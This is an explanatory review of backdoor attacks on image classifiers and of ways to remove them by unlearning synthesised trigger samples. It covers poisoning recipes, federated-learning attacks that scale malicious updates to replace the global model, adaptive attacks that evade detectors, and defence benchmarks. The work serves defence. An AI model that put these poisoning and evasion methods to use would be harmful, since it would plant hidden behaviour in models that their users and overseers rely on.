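# Removing backdoors from a trained model by unlearning synthesised trigger samples, and the cost in accuracy

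## Backdoors, federated training and how removal is measured

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. An image classifier with a backdoor classifies ordinary pictures about as well as any other classifier, but when a picture contains the trigger, it outputs a label the attacker chose (the target class), almost regardless of what the picture shows. Some defences try to repair the model after training. The defender usually does not know the trigger, so they synthesise inputs that act like it and train the model further until it stops responding to them. The repaired model is often less accurate on ordinary inputs, partly because the same neurons can serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task (neuron entanglement).

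*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, distinguishes backdoors from adversarial examples, the better-known way of fooling a classifier. An adversarial example is a change crafted for one image. It fails on other images but works on models nobody has tampered with. A backdoor trigger works on arbitrary images, but only if the model contains the backdoor.

### Planting a backdoor

The usual method is data poisoning, which means tampering with the training set. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the recipe that many later attacks follow. The attacker picks a random fraction of the training images, stamps the trigger on copies of them, changes the labels of those copies to the target class and adds them to the training set. Training then runs as usual. The poisoned images show different things but share one small pattern and one label, so the network can fit them by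 learning that the pattern means the label. That learned mapping is the trigger-to-target association. In the notation of Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, the attacker wants a classifier $f$ with

$$f(x) = y, \qquad f(\mathcal{B}(x)) = c(y),$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its true class, $\mathcal{B}$ the function that applies the trigger, and $c(y)$ the label the attacker wants. Most often $c(y)$ is the same target class for every $y$.

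Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 pairs of source and target digits. Error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than for a network without the backdoor, and the backdoored network gave the attacker's label on at least 99.91% of triggered images. In a second experiment, the trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the network classified 90.3% of the stop signs that carried it as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the network without the backdoor. A buyer who tests such a model on held-out images won't find the backdoor, because none of those images carries the trigger.

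A patch trigger, as in the experiments above, overwrites a fixed group of pixels, but other triggers can be harder to see. A blended trigger mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) computed the blend as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $k$ is the pattern, $x$ is the original image and $\alpha$ is the blend ratio. In a training set of around 600,000 face images, 115 poisoned samples were enough for an attack success rate above 80%. A warping trigger adds no content and instead bends the image slightly along a fixed, smooth displacement field. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a model backdoored with the warping attack WaNet classified 94.15% of clean images correctly and sent 99.55% of warped ones to the target class.

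A sample-specific trigger differs from image to image. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses an encoder network to hide a short string in each image as faint noise. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) trains a generator whose triggers do not work when moved to another image. These triggers are harder for a defender to synthesise because, as Li and colleagues point out, synthesis methods look for one pattern that makes the model assign any image to the target class, and these attacks do not use one.

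### Federated training

In federated learning many clients, for instance phones or hospitals, train one model together while each keeps its own data. The standard algorithm, federated averaging, comes from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). At the start of round $t$ the server sends out the current parameters $W^t$. Client $i$, who holds $n_i$ examples, trains on them for a while and returns updated parameters $W_i^t$. The server then takes a weighted average over the $N$ clients:

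$$W^{t+1} = \frac{n_1 W_1^t + n_2 W_2^t + \dots + n_N W_N^t}{n_1 + n_2 + \dots + n_N}.$$

The examples never leave the clients, which protects their privacy but also makes an attack harder to detect. A malicious client can poison its own data as described above and return the resulting parameters like any other client. The server receives only the parameters, not the triggered images or their labels. In the threat model of *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026), the server therefore knows neither the trigger nor which clients are malicious.

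Averaging gives some protection. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) reports that the naive attack fails because the other clients' contributions cancel most of the poisoned one and the joint model soon forgets the backdoor. The attacker can overcome this by scaling up the update. Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data and one of them wants to replace the global model $W^t$ with $X$. It returns $W^t + 10(X - W^t)$. After averaging, the next global model is $X$ plus a tenth of the sum of the honest clients' changes, which are small close to convergence. The scaled update is large and so fairly conspicuous. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes a slower attack, in which groups of malicious clients submit poisoned updates over several rounds and embed the backdoor gradually, whereas a lone attacker's backdoor may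 fade.

Many defences inspect clients' updates during training and discard or shrink the suspicious ones. Malicious updates are hard to identify because a malicious client also trains on clean data, so much of its update is legitimate, and because honest clients with different data send updates that differ from one another. Honest training does little to remove a backdoor that gets past these defences, because honest clients have no triggered images and so no term in their training loss directly penalises the association between the trigger and the target label.

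Wehbi and colleagues measured how well backdoors survive filtering. With no defence, 98.39% of triggered CIFAR-10 images were classified as the target class. FLAME, which clusters the updates by direction, clips them and adds noise, reduced this to 67.94%. FLTrust, which scores each update against clean data held by the server, reduced it to 68.43%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 81.67% to 56.96% with FLAME and 65.16% with FLTrust. The figures average over three types of attack with 20 to 40% of clients malicious, which is a severe test, and they come from a paper proposing a competing defence. I would treat the exact numbers with caution, but filtering clearly can leave a working backdoor in the final model.

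### What the defender holds

That leaves repair after training. Wang and colleagues assume a defender with the trained model, some correctly labelled samples and enough computing power to modify the model. The original training data may be out of reach, in which case retraining from scratch is impossible. (A federated server could in principle start again, but with the same malicious clients.)

The labelled samples form the reference set, which is usually small. In *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, several methods fine-tune on 5% of the training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Wehbi and colleagues used 500 images from the test set.

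Further training on clean examples alone does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The resulting model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on Swedish signs with the trigger, while a network trained without the backdoor showed no comparable drop. The defender needs inputs that set off the backdoor, and the reference set contains none.

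### Forgetting data and forgetting a behaviour

Machine unlearning grew largely out of privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which let people demand the erasure of their data. A trained model may still carry traces of that data. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines the task as taking a model trained on a dataset $D$ and a request to remove a subset $S$, and producing a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without $S$. Exact methods speed up retraining, and approximate methods alter the parameters directly. In both cases, whoever runs the procedure knows which examples to forget.

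*InstantForget* (2026) describes backdoor unlearning as forgetting the association between trigger and target while preserving clean accuracy, whereas data deletion targets the influence of particular training examples. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue for separate terms for the two. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the training algorithm, $D$ the full training set, $S$ the examples the defender can identify, and $S^{\text{full}}$ all the training examples that carry the unwanted behaviour. "Untraining" aims for the model $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S)$, and "unlearning" for $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$. They classify erasing backdoors as unlearning.

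The distinction has practical consequences. Say an attacker planted 1,000 poisoned images and the defender has found 800. Perfect untraining yields the model that would have come from training with the other 200 still in place, and given that Chen and colleagues needed 115, that model may well have a working backdoor. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) writes the fraction found as

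$$\gamma = \frac{|D_{\text{forget}}|}{|D_m|},$$

with $D_m$ the full set of manipulated examples, and notes that the task gets harder as $\gamma$ falls. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in which methods built for $\gamma = 1$ failed catastrophically once part of the corrupted data stayed hidden. For a federated server that has only the final model and a reference set, $\gamma$ is zero. It must manufacture stand-ins, the trigger-like samples. Even real poisoned samples do not guarantee success: *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the word "unlearning", points to tests with forget sets made up entirely of poison in which existing methods often failed to remove the induced behaviour.

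### Measuring removal

Without a cleanly retrained model to compare against, researchers judge a repair by how the model behaves. They plant the backdoor themselves, so unlike a real defender they can apply the true trigger to test images. Write $x'$ for a test image $x$ with the trigger applied, $y$ for its true class and $t$ for the target class. Three quantities matter:

- Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered test images with $f(x) = y$.
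- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images with $f(x') = t$. Images that belong to class $t$ anyway are best left out, since they would count as successes without any backdoor.
- Restored accuracy is the share of triggered test images with $f(x') = y$. Wu and colleagues call it robust accuracy, and *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) calls it poisoned accuracy.

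When images from the target class $t$ are excluded, no prediction can equal both $t$ and the true label $y$, so attack success rate (ASR) and restored accuracy add up to at most 1. The remainder is the fraction of triggered images that the model misclassifies as a class other than $t$.

An invented example shows why the shortfall matters. A test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes. Excluding the target class leaves 900 images to stamp with the trigger. Two defenders repair the same backdoored model in different ways.

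| | Backdoored model | Repair A | Repair B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered images sent to the target class | 882 | 9 | 9 |
| Triggered images sent to their true class | 9 | 180 | 792 |
| Triggered images sent to another wrong class | 9 | 711 | 99 |
| ASR | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Restored accuracy | 1% | 20% | 88% |
| Clean accuracy | 92% | 91% | 91% |

The repairs have the same ASR and clean accuracy, but after repair A the model still misclassifies four out of five triggered images. The attacker can no longer choose the model's answer but can still make it wrong, which Gu and colleagues count as success in an untargeted attack. If the image is a stop sign, a wrong answer may be harmful even if the attacker didn't choose it.

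Summary scores can hide the same problem. The defence effectiveness rating in BackdoorBench takes the drop in ASR, subtracts the drop in clean accuracy, adds 1 and halves the result. Both repairs score 0.98. Wu and colleagues also define a robust improvement rate, which replaces the drop in ASR with the gain in restored accuracy. On this measure, repair A scores 0.59 and repair B scores 0.93.

The gap also appears with real defences. In BackdoorBench, most combinations of attack and defence come close to ASR + restored accuracy = 1 on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, but fall well short of it on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the number of classes, which is 100 and 200 in the two harder sets. That cannot be the whole explanation, because GTSRB has 43 classes to CIFAR-10's ten and also comes close to 1. Much of the shortfall probably arises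 because the two harder sets are difficult to classify even without a backdoor. The same network, trained normally, reaches 98.11% clean accuracy on GTSRB and 93.65% on CIFAR-10, but 70.97% on CIFAR-100 and 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet. A model that misclassifies four in ten clean images is unlikely to do better on triggered ones. Restored accuracy is therefore most informative when compared with clean accuracy. Repair B's 88%, for example, is close to the best one could expect from a model that scores 91% on clean images.

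For a similar reason, ASR stays above zero even in a model with no backdoor. If a ten-class model misclassifies 22% of ordinary images and its errors are spread evenly, it assigns about 2.4% of the images from other classes to any given class.

Published evaluations often measure only clean accuracy and ASR. Wehbi and colleagues use these as their primary metrics, and their formal condition for eliminating a backdoor requires only that a triggered input no longer receive the target label. Under repair A, 99% of the triggered images meet this condition. All of these measurements use the attacker's original trigger. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes alternative triggers, which are different input patterns that activate the same backdoor, so a low ASR and high restored accuracy do not show that the backdoor is gone.

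## Reconstructing a trigger from the trained model

The model itself is the best guide for synthesising triggered images, because it still contains the association between the trigger and the target class. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that makes the model output one particular class whatever the image shows. However, such a change can exist for reasons unrelated to any backdoor.

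### What counts as a trigger-like sample

An exact definition needs a comparison with a model that the defender does not have. Let $f$ be the backdoored model, $t$ its target class, and $f_0$ the model that the same training would have produced without the poisoned images. Take a clean image $x$ from a class other than $t$ and a synthesised transformation $T$, for example one that pastes a patch onto the image. Then $T(x)$ is a trigger-like sample if

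$$f(T(x)) = t \quad\text{and}\quad f_0(T(x)) \neq t,$$

and if $T$ has the same effect on most other images. Resemblance to the attacker's trigger plays no part in this. $T(x)$ may look nothing like a triggered image and still qualify, while a near-perfect copy of the trigger fails if the model classifies the image correctly anyway.

Because $T$ must work on most images, the definition excludes an adversarial perturbation fitted to a single photograph. The comparison with $f_0$ excludes natural features of the target class. Suppose a defender pastes a small pair of antlers onto photographs and the model classifies every photograph as deer. A clean model would probably do the same. Training the model to ignore antlers could make it worse at recognising deer and leave the backdoor in place. A universal adversarial patch is less recognisable but can cause the same confusion, because it pushes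 most images into one class even in a clean model. *UMA* (Zhao, Li and Chen, 2024) traces such patches mainly to features that the model learned from ordinary images of that class.

The definition is weakest for sample-specific triggers, where $T$ computes a new pattern for every image. A rule that finds whatever perturbation fools $f$ on a given image does the same. Only the comparison with $f_0$ distinguishes that rule from a backdoor trigger, and defenders have to replace $f_0$ with something they can measure.

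### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al.) searches for a class that every image can be pushed into with an unusually small change. In a clean model, pushing every image into one given class takes a sizeable change. In a backdoored model, the trigger already does this for the target class, so the smallest change that works can be no larger than the trigger, which attackers tend to keep small to avoid notice.

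They describe a candidate trigger by a mask $m$ and a pattern $\Delta$. At row $i$, column $j$ and colour channel $c$, the stamped image is

$$A(x,m,\Delta)_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c}.$$

The mask holds one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. At 1 the pattern replaces the pixel, and at 0 the pixel stays as it was. Values in between mix the two. For example, with a mask value of 0.25, a pixel of brightness 100 and a pattern value of 200 give 125. Real patch triggers use only 0 and 1, but allowing values in between lets gradient descent adjust the mask gradually.

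For each class $k$, the defender then solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\ \sum_{x \in X} \ell\bigl(k, f(A(x,m,\Delta))\bigr) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1,$$

where $X$ is a set of clean images and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss. The first term rewards patterns that send the images to class $k$. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the mask's entries, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. Without it the search could cover the whole image with a picture of class $k$. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the images still end up in class $k$.

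The defender does not know the target class, so the search runs once per class, which is slow when there are many. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it took 5.2 hours on one graphics card, at 14.6 seconds a label. Wang and colleagues cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping the search early for every label, then finishing it only for the 100 most suspicious labels and another 100 chosen at random.

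The result is one candidate trigger per class, each with a mask size $n_k = \lVert m_k\rVert_1$. To decide whether any of them is abnormally small, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect:

$$\text{MAD} = 1.4826 \cdot \operatorname{median}_k\,\bigl|n_k - \operatorname{median}(n)\bigr|, \qquad \text{index}_k = \frac{|n_k - \operatorname{median}(n)|}{\text{MAD}}.$$

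The constant 1.4826 scales the MAD to estimate the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. A class counts as a backdoor target if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

With their code, Wang and colleagues published the output for a backdoored traffic-sign classifier trained on GTSRB. The median mask size over its 43 classes is 64.47, the MAD is 13.24, and label 33 has a mask size of 16.12. Its index is

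$$\frac{64.47 - 16.12}{13.24} = \frac{48.35}{13.24} \approx 3.65,$$

well above 2. (The division reproduces the published index, so the printed MAD evidently includes the constant already.) In images of 32 by 32 pixels, the typical class needs about 6% of the picture and label 33 needs 1.6%. Working backwards, the threshold of 2 corresponds to a mask size of $64.47 - 2 \times 13.24 \approx 38$. If the smallest pattern that activated a backdoor in this model had a mask size of 45, the test would miss it, even if the pattern worked on every image.

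Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored models. Four had a white square in the corner as the trigger. The other two came from the earlier Trojan Attack, which designs its trigger to activate chosen neurons strongly. All six models had an index above 3, and all their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The test also wrongly flagged 23 labels in the 1,283-label face model and one in a Trojan Attack model.

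Every reversed trigger had a success rate above 97.5%, but some differed a good deal from the originals. The table compares their mask sizes and the average activation of the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that are most relevant to the backdoor.

| Model | Original mask size | Reversed mask size | Activation, clean images | Activation, reversed trigger | Activation, original trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
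| Digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12.00 | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 16 | 14.71 | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 25 | 22.79 | 137.21 | 1003.56 | 1172.29 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 576 | 171.11 | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 |

In the two Trojan Attack models, the reversed trigger is six to eleven times smaller than the original and sits in a different part of the image. It still activates the backdoor, but it raises the activation of the relevant neurons to only about half the level that the original produces, compared with 74 to 89% in the other four models. A defender who trains the model to ignore the reversed trigger therefore cannot assume that the model will also ignore the stronger original.

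### One backdoor, many triggers

The L1 penalty explains part of the mismatch, since it removes every pixel that isn't needed to activate the backdoor. A more basic reason is that the model can generalise from the one trigger it saw in training to a whole family of triggers. Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, planted a backdoor with a single 3 by 3 pixel patch and ran the inversion repeatedly from different random starting points. The results varied widely and formed a continuous region in the space of possible patches, and many of them worked better than the attacker's own patch. Qiao and colleagues call this family the valid trigger distribution. A single inversion returns one point in it, which may be far from the original trigger.

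They propose to learn the distribution with a generator, a small network that turns random noise $z$ into patches. The usual ways of training a generator need examples of what it should produce, and here nobody has any. The defender can only propose a patch and measure how well it works. Let $S(\Delta)$ be the probability that the model gives to the target class when images carry patch $\Delta$. The max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA) trains several generators, each with its own success threshold $\beta_i$, by minimising

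$$L_i = \max\bigl(0,\ \beta_i - S(G_i(z))\bigr) - \alpha\,\hat{H}(G_i).$$

Here $\hat{H}$ is a second network's estimate of the entropy of the generator's output, meaning how varied its patches are. With $\beta_i = 0.8$, a patch that scores 0.6 incurs a loss of 0.2, while patches scoring 0.82 and 0.99 both incur none. Once a generator's patches pass the threshold, making them stronger does not lower its loss; only making them more varied does. Its patches therefore spread out over the region where $S$ exceeds $\beta_i$. Generators with thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 cover nested regions, like the contour lines of a hill, and together approximate its shape (the staircase in the name). With the weight $\alpha = 0$, the generator collapsed onto a few patches, and with $\alpha = 10$ it produced patches that did not work. Qiao and colleagues settled on 0.1.

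The main test was designed to cover 3-by-3 patches systematically. Black and white pixels allow $2^9 = 512$ patterns, and dropping those that are rotations, reflections or inversions of others leaves 51. They backdoored a CIFAR-10 model with each pattern, then fine-tuned it on correctly labelled images carrying generated patches. As a baseline, they did the same with a single reverse-engineered patch, ten times per model. Average ASR started at 98.7%. With the 0.9 generator it fell to 3.4%, close to the 2.4% reached with the attacker's true patch. In the worst run, ASR was 5.9% with the generator and over 51% with a single reverse-engineered patch.

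The baseline had no size penalty because it searched directly over the nine pixels. Its failures therefore come from using one pattern when the model responds to many. For example, a model backdoored with a checkerboard trigger also responded to the checkerboard's negative and to patterns in between, so a defender who recovered the negative could leave the original working. The setting made the task easier for both methods, though, because the defender knew the size of the patch and had 8,000 labelled images, far more than the 500 that Wehbi and colleagues allow a federated server.

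### Triggers that no patch reproduces

The mask-and-pattern formula also assumes that the trigger puts the same values into the same pixels of every image. With a warping trigger, each pixel's new value depends on the image, so no fixed $\Delta$ can reproduce the trigger. A sample-specific trigger also has no single pattern to find.

Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, move the search to the network's internal features. They split the model into a part $h$, which runs from the input to the last convolutional layer, and a part $g$, which turns those features into a class. In six kinds of backdoored model they found that triggered images share nearly the same values on a small group of features, whatever else the picture contains. Geometrically, those images lie on a hyperplane. This makes sense for a backdoor that has to work on any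 image, and it holds for warps as well as patches. Their method, FeatureRE, searches for a transformation $T$ of the input (an image-to-image network) and a mask $q$ over features:

$$\min_{T,\,q}\ \ell\bigl(t,\ g((1-q)\odot h(x) + q\odot p)\bigr), \qquad p = \operatorname{mean}\bigl(q \odot h(T(X))\bigr),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. In words, take an ordinary image's features, overwrite the few that $q$ selects with the average values that $T$ produces, and see whether the class changes to $t$. Three constraints keep the search honest: $T(x)$ must stay close to $x$, the selected features must vary little across transformed images, and $q$ may select only about 5% of the features. A class counts as a target if the result succeeds more than 80% of the time.

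One test on CIFAR-10 used 20 backdoored and 20 clean models per attack, and ten clean images per class. K-Arm, a pixel-space method, judged every model correctly when the trigger was a patch, but only 73% of models for warps and 55% for input-aware triggers, where guessing would give 50%. FeatureRE judged 98% correctly for patches, 93% for warps and 95% for input-aware triggers. Wang, Mei and colleagues tested an attacker who knows about FeatureRE and adds a training term that mixes backdoor features with ordinary ones. This reduced its detection accuracy to 65%, but it also reduced the model's clean accuracy by seven points and the attack success rate by six.

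FeatureRE still searches class by class. BTI-DBF, from Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, drops the search over classes and starts from the ordinary features instead. It looks for a feature mask $q$ such that the selected features classify clean images correctly and the remaining ones do not:

$$\min_q\ \ell\bigl(y,\ g(h(x)\odot q)\bigr) - \ell\bigl(y,\ g(h(x)\odot(1-q))\bigr).$$

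It treats the features that $q$ leaves out as the backdoor's features. A generator then learns to alter images so that the features $q$ selects stay the same and the others change as much as possible. The defender can fine-tune the model on the generated images with their true labels.

In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found a flaw in the first step. Nothing limits the size of $q$, so the easiest solution is to select nearly every feature. The second term then becomes large simply because $g$ has almost no features to classify from. In a model with a patch backdoor, the mask selected 8,054 of 8,192 features, and the loss on the remainder was 2.17, close to the 2.30 that uniform guessing gives with ten classes. Adding an L1 penalty on $q$ reduced the selection to 2,259 features and greatly improved detection. But $g$ then classified clean images almost correctly from the remaining features,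 with a loss of 0.26, so even the corrected mask had hardly isolated the patch. Xu, Liu and colleagues conclude that simple patches affect the features less than warps do, and that feature-space methods depend on a strong effect.

The detector BAN also uses information from the weights. It multiplies each neuron's weights by a factor close to 1, chosen to maximise the model's error on clean images. The resulting misclassifications are spread across the classes in a clean model, but in a backdoored model many of them fall in the target class, because the perturbation also activates the neurons that link the trigger to that class. BAN then passes on only the features outside a penalised mask, which strengthens the effect, and checks whether the predictions concentrate in one class.

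The next table shows how many of the 20 models in each row each method flagged in Xu, Liu and colleagues' tests with one architecture on CIFAR-10. It includes *UNICORN* (2023). Like Neural Cleanse, UNICORN runs one inversion per label, but it first maps the image into other spaces, where a warp or a colour shift may have a simpler form.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF | BTI-DBF with penalty | BAN |
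|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean models) | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch (BadNets) | 20 | 14 | 18 | 5 | 18 | 20 |
| Faint blended picture | 20 | 20 | 19 | 0 | 20 | 18 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 11 | 15 | 20 | 7 | 18 | 20 |
| Input-aware | 0 | 15 | 11 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Colour quantisation | 0 | 12 | 17 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Neural Cleanse works perfectly on the first two kinds of trigger but fails on the last two. It also detects the blended picture, which covers the whole image, presumably because a small patch can activate that backdoor too, even though the patch looks nothing like the trigger. The newer methods do better on the last two kinds than on the first two, and some do worse than Neural Cleanse on the oldest and simplest attack.

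Flagging a model is easier than producing samples good enough to repair it. BAN produces no triggered images and instead repairs the model by training it under the neuron noise. *REFINE* (2025) compared BTI-DBF's reconstructions with the real triggers and found a good match for a patch but a very different pattern for a blended picture. This is consistent with the repair results of Xu, Liu and colleagues. When they fine-tuned models on BTI-DBF's generated images, ASR fell to 13% for the patch and below 5% for the warp, the input-aware trigger and colour quantisation, but stayed at 100% for the blended picture. FeatureRE's repair acts directly on the selected features. Its developers report an average ASR of 0.26% afterwards, in tests that did not include patch triggers. Xu, Liu and colleagues also measured ASR near zero for warps and input-aware triggers, but 99.8% for patches.

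### When the target class has its own shortcuts

Large triggers cause a further problem. If the smallest pattern that activates a backdoor covers, say, a tenth of the image, a pattern built from natural features of some class may be just as small. The outlier test then finds no outlier, and the search within the target class may return the natural pattern instead of the trigger.

Zhao and colleagues deal with this by removing the natural features before they invert. For each class $k$ they make a copy $f'$ of the model and train it to stop recognising class $k$. Write $f_k(x)$ for the score (logit) that the model gives to class $k$, $X_k$ for clean images of that class and $X_o$ for clean images of all others. The copy minimises

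$$\sum_{x\in X_k} \bigl|f'_k(x) - l_k\bigr| + \sum_{x\in X_o} \ell\bigl(y, f'(x)\bigr) + \beta \sum_{x\in X_o} \bigl\lVert f'(x) - f(x)\bigr\rVert.$$

The constant $l_k$ is the average score that the original model gives to class $k$ on images of other classes. The first term trains the copy to score images of class $k$ no higher for that class than it scores other images. The other terms preserve the copy's behaviour on the remaining classes, and Zhao and colleagues also freeze the first 40 to 50% of the layers. They hope that a backdoor into class $k$ survives this training, because it starts from images of other classes. They then run an inversion in the style of Neural Cleanse on the copy, where a universal adversarial patch has much less to exploit.

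Some natural features survive the first check, so the defender runs a second. They train a rough model from fresh weights on the clean data and try the reversed pattern on it. If the pattern succeeds on 30% or more of the images, they discard it as a natural feature. The rough model stands in for $f_0$ and takes little compute to train. Of all these methods, this check comes closest to testing the definition directly.

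The evaluation covered 1,700 models. A thousand came from a 2022 competition whose organisers made the backdoored half resemble clean models as closely as they could. On these, the method's area under the ROC curve was 91%. This is the chance that a random backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 50% is guessing. Neural Cleanse reached 71.8% and K-Arm 50%. On CIFAR-10 models with five other attacks, including a patch covering 14% of the image, the full method scored 91.2%, the version without the transfer check 89.6%, and plain inversion 65.6%. Most of the gain therefore comes from unlearning the class first. The transfer check mainly reduces false alarms, from 24% to 6.4%, but it also discards some real triggers. For composite triggers, which an attacker assembles from the features of existing classes, the method missed 4% of backdoored models without the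 check and 28% with it, because clean models respond to such features too, which makes these triggers harder to distinguish from false alarms.

### Treating compact and diffuse triggers differently

A failed inversion can still be informative. In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) choose the repair based on the size of the recovered mask. They use a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a pair of thin matrices whose product $\Delta W$ is added to a frozen weight matrix $W$, so training changes only a few thousand numbers.

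The method first uses adapters to find the target class. For each class, it fits an adapter that pushes the model towards that class, then measures how large the adapter's weight change $\Delta W$ is relative to the original weights $W$ and how closely the two align. A backdoored model already contains a shortcut into the target class, so the adapter for that class should need only a small change in a direction the weights already support. The class with the best combination of high alignment and small relative size is the suspect. The method runs this test once with clean images and once with images synthesised from the model. If the two runs disagree, it treats a small group of classes as suspects.

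Next they run a mask-and-pattern inversion on the suspect class from three random starts and keep the smallest mask. If the mask is compact, as it was in about 71% of settings, they stamp the trigger onto 2,000 clean images, keep the true labels and train an adapter on these images. If the mask is large and diffuse, they assume the search has failed and briefly fine-tune the model on clean images alone. They reason that a trigger which alters the whole image relies on features that clean images also use, so ordinary training disturbs it.

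Xu, Liu and colleagues' figures for plain fine-tuning on clean images only partly support this. As expected, ASR fell from 99% to 1% for warps and from 98% to under 1% for input-aware triggers, and stayed at 88% for patches. But it also stayed at 99.99% for the blended picture, which alters the whole image. The rule works for such a backdoor only if the inversion happens to find a compact substitute, as Neural Cleanse seems to have done in the detection tests.

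Arazzi and Nocera tested four datasets, four architectures and three triggers (patch, blend and warp), with 20% of the training data poisoned. Their method ranked the true target class first in 86.7% of models, against 79.6% for K-Arm and 35.1% for Neural Cleanse. The Neural Cleanse figure is surprisingly low, since in tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues it flagged 51 of 60 models with the same three kinds of trigger, although flagging a model is easier than naming the class. Configuration may account for some of the gap, as Wang and colleagues warn on their code page that wrong settings often lead to poor detection. Lower poisoning rates also make the target harder to find. On CIFAR-10, the suspected classes included the true target in 96% of models at 20% poisoning but in only 42% at 1%, and attackers can succeed with much less than 1%.

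When the method had identified the right class, repair left an average ASR of 19.9% and a median of 9.7%. The average is higher because of a few bad cases. DenseNet kept an ASR of 92% for warps on CIFAR-10 and 74% for patches on CIFAR-100, so a compact trigger does not guarantee that repair will remove the backdoor. The figures may be somewhat optimistic because Arazzi and Nocera keep the training checkpoint with the lowest ASR among those that lose at most five points of clean accuracy. A defender who does not know the real trigger could apply that rule only with the reconstructed trigger.

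The hardest case was Narcissus, a clean-label attack in which the attacker changes no labels and adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. In models backdoored this way, inversion found a compact trigger for every class, covering 30 to 50 of 1,024 pixels and succeeding about 96% of the time. (Elsewhere the paper describes the same triggers as large and diffuse, which is hard to reconcile with those sizes.) The true target's mask was the sixth smallest of ten in one architecture and the ninth smallest in another, so an outlier test could not identify it.

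The reconstructed trigger was still useful to a defender who already knew the class. Unlearning it in a ResNet-18 model cut ASR from about 100% to 1.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points. Without that knowledge, a defender might unlearn the reconstructed triggers of all ten classes to be safe. Doing this removed the backdoor from the same ResNet-18 model but lowered clean accuracy by 22 points. In a VGG-19 model, it lowered clean accuracy by 13 points and ASR stayed at 100%.

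## Adversarial perturbations in place of the trigger

Trigger inversion reconstructs a pattern once, and the quality of the repair depends on that pattern. Adversarial unlearning searches for a new perturbation against the current model at every training step. Once the model resists one perturbation, the search has to find another, so the defender no longer depends on a single reconstruction. However, many of these perturbations are unrelated to the backdoor, and training the model to resist them can lower its clean accuracy.

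### The min-max objective

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, write the problem as

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le C}\ H(\delta,\theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\bigl(y_i, f_\theta(x_i+\delta)\bigr),$$

where the $x_i$ are the clean images in the reference set and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The inner problem holds the model fixed and looks for the perturbation $\delta$, no larger than $C$, that does most damage to its predictions. The outer problem then changes the parameters so that the model classifies the perturbed images correctly.

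Adversarial training, a standard defence against adversarial examples, has the same form but gives each image its own perturbation. Zeng and colleagues use one $\delta$ for all images because a trigger has to work on any image. They search for a $\delta$ that moves images away from their true class, without specifying which wrong class they should move to, so the defender doesn't need to know the target class, and there may be several. Neural Cleanse fits the same scheme, except that it solves the inner problem only once per class.

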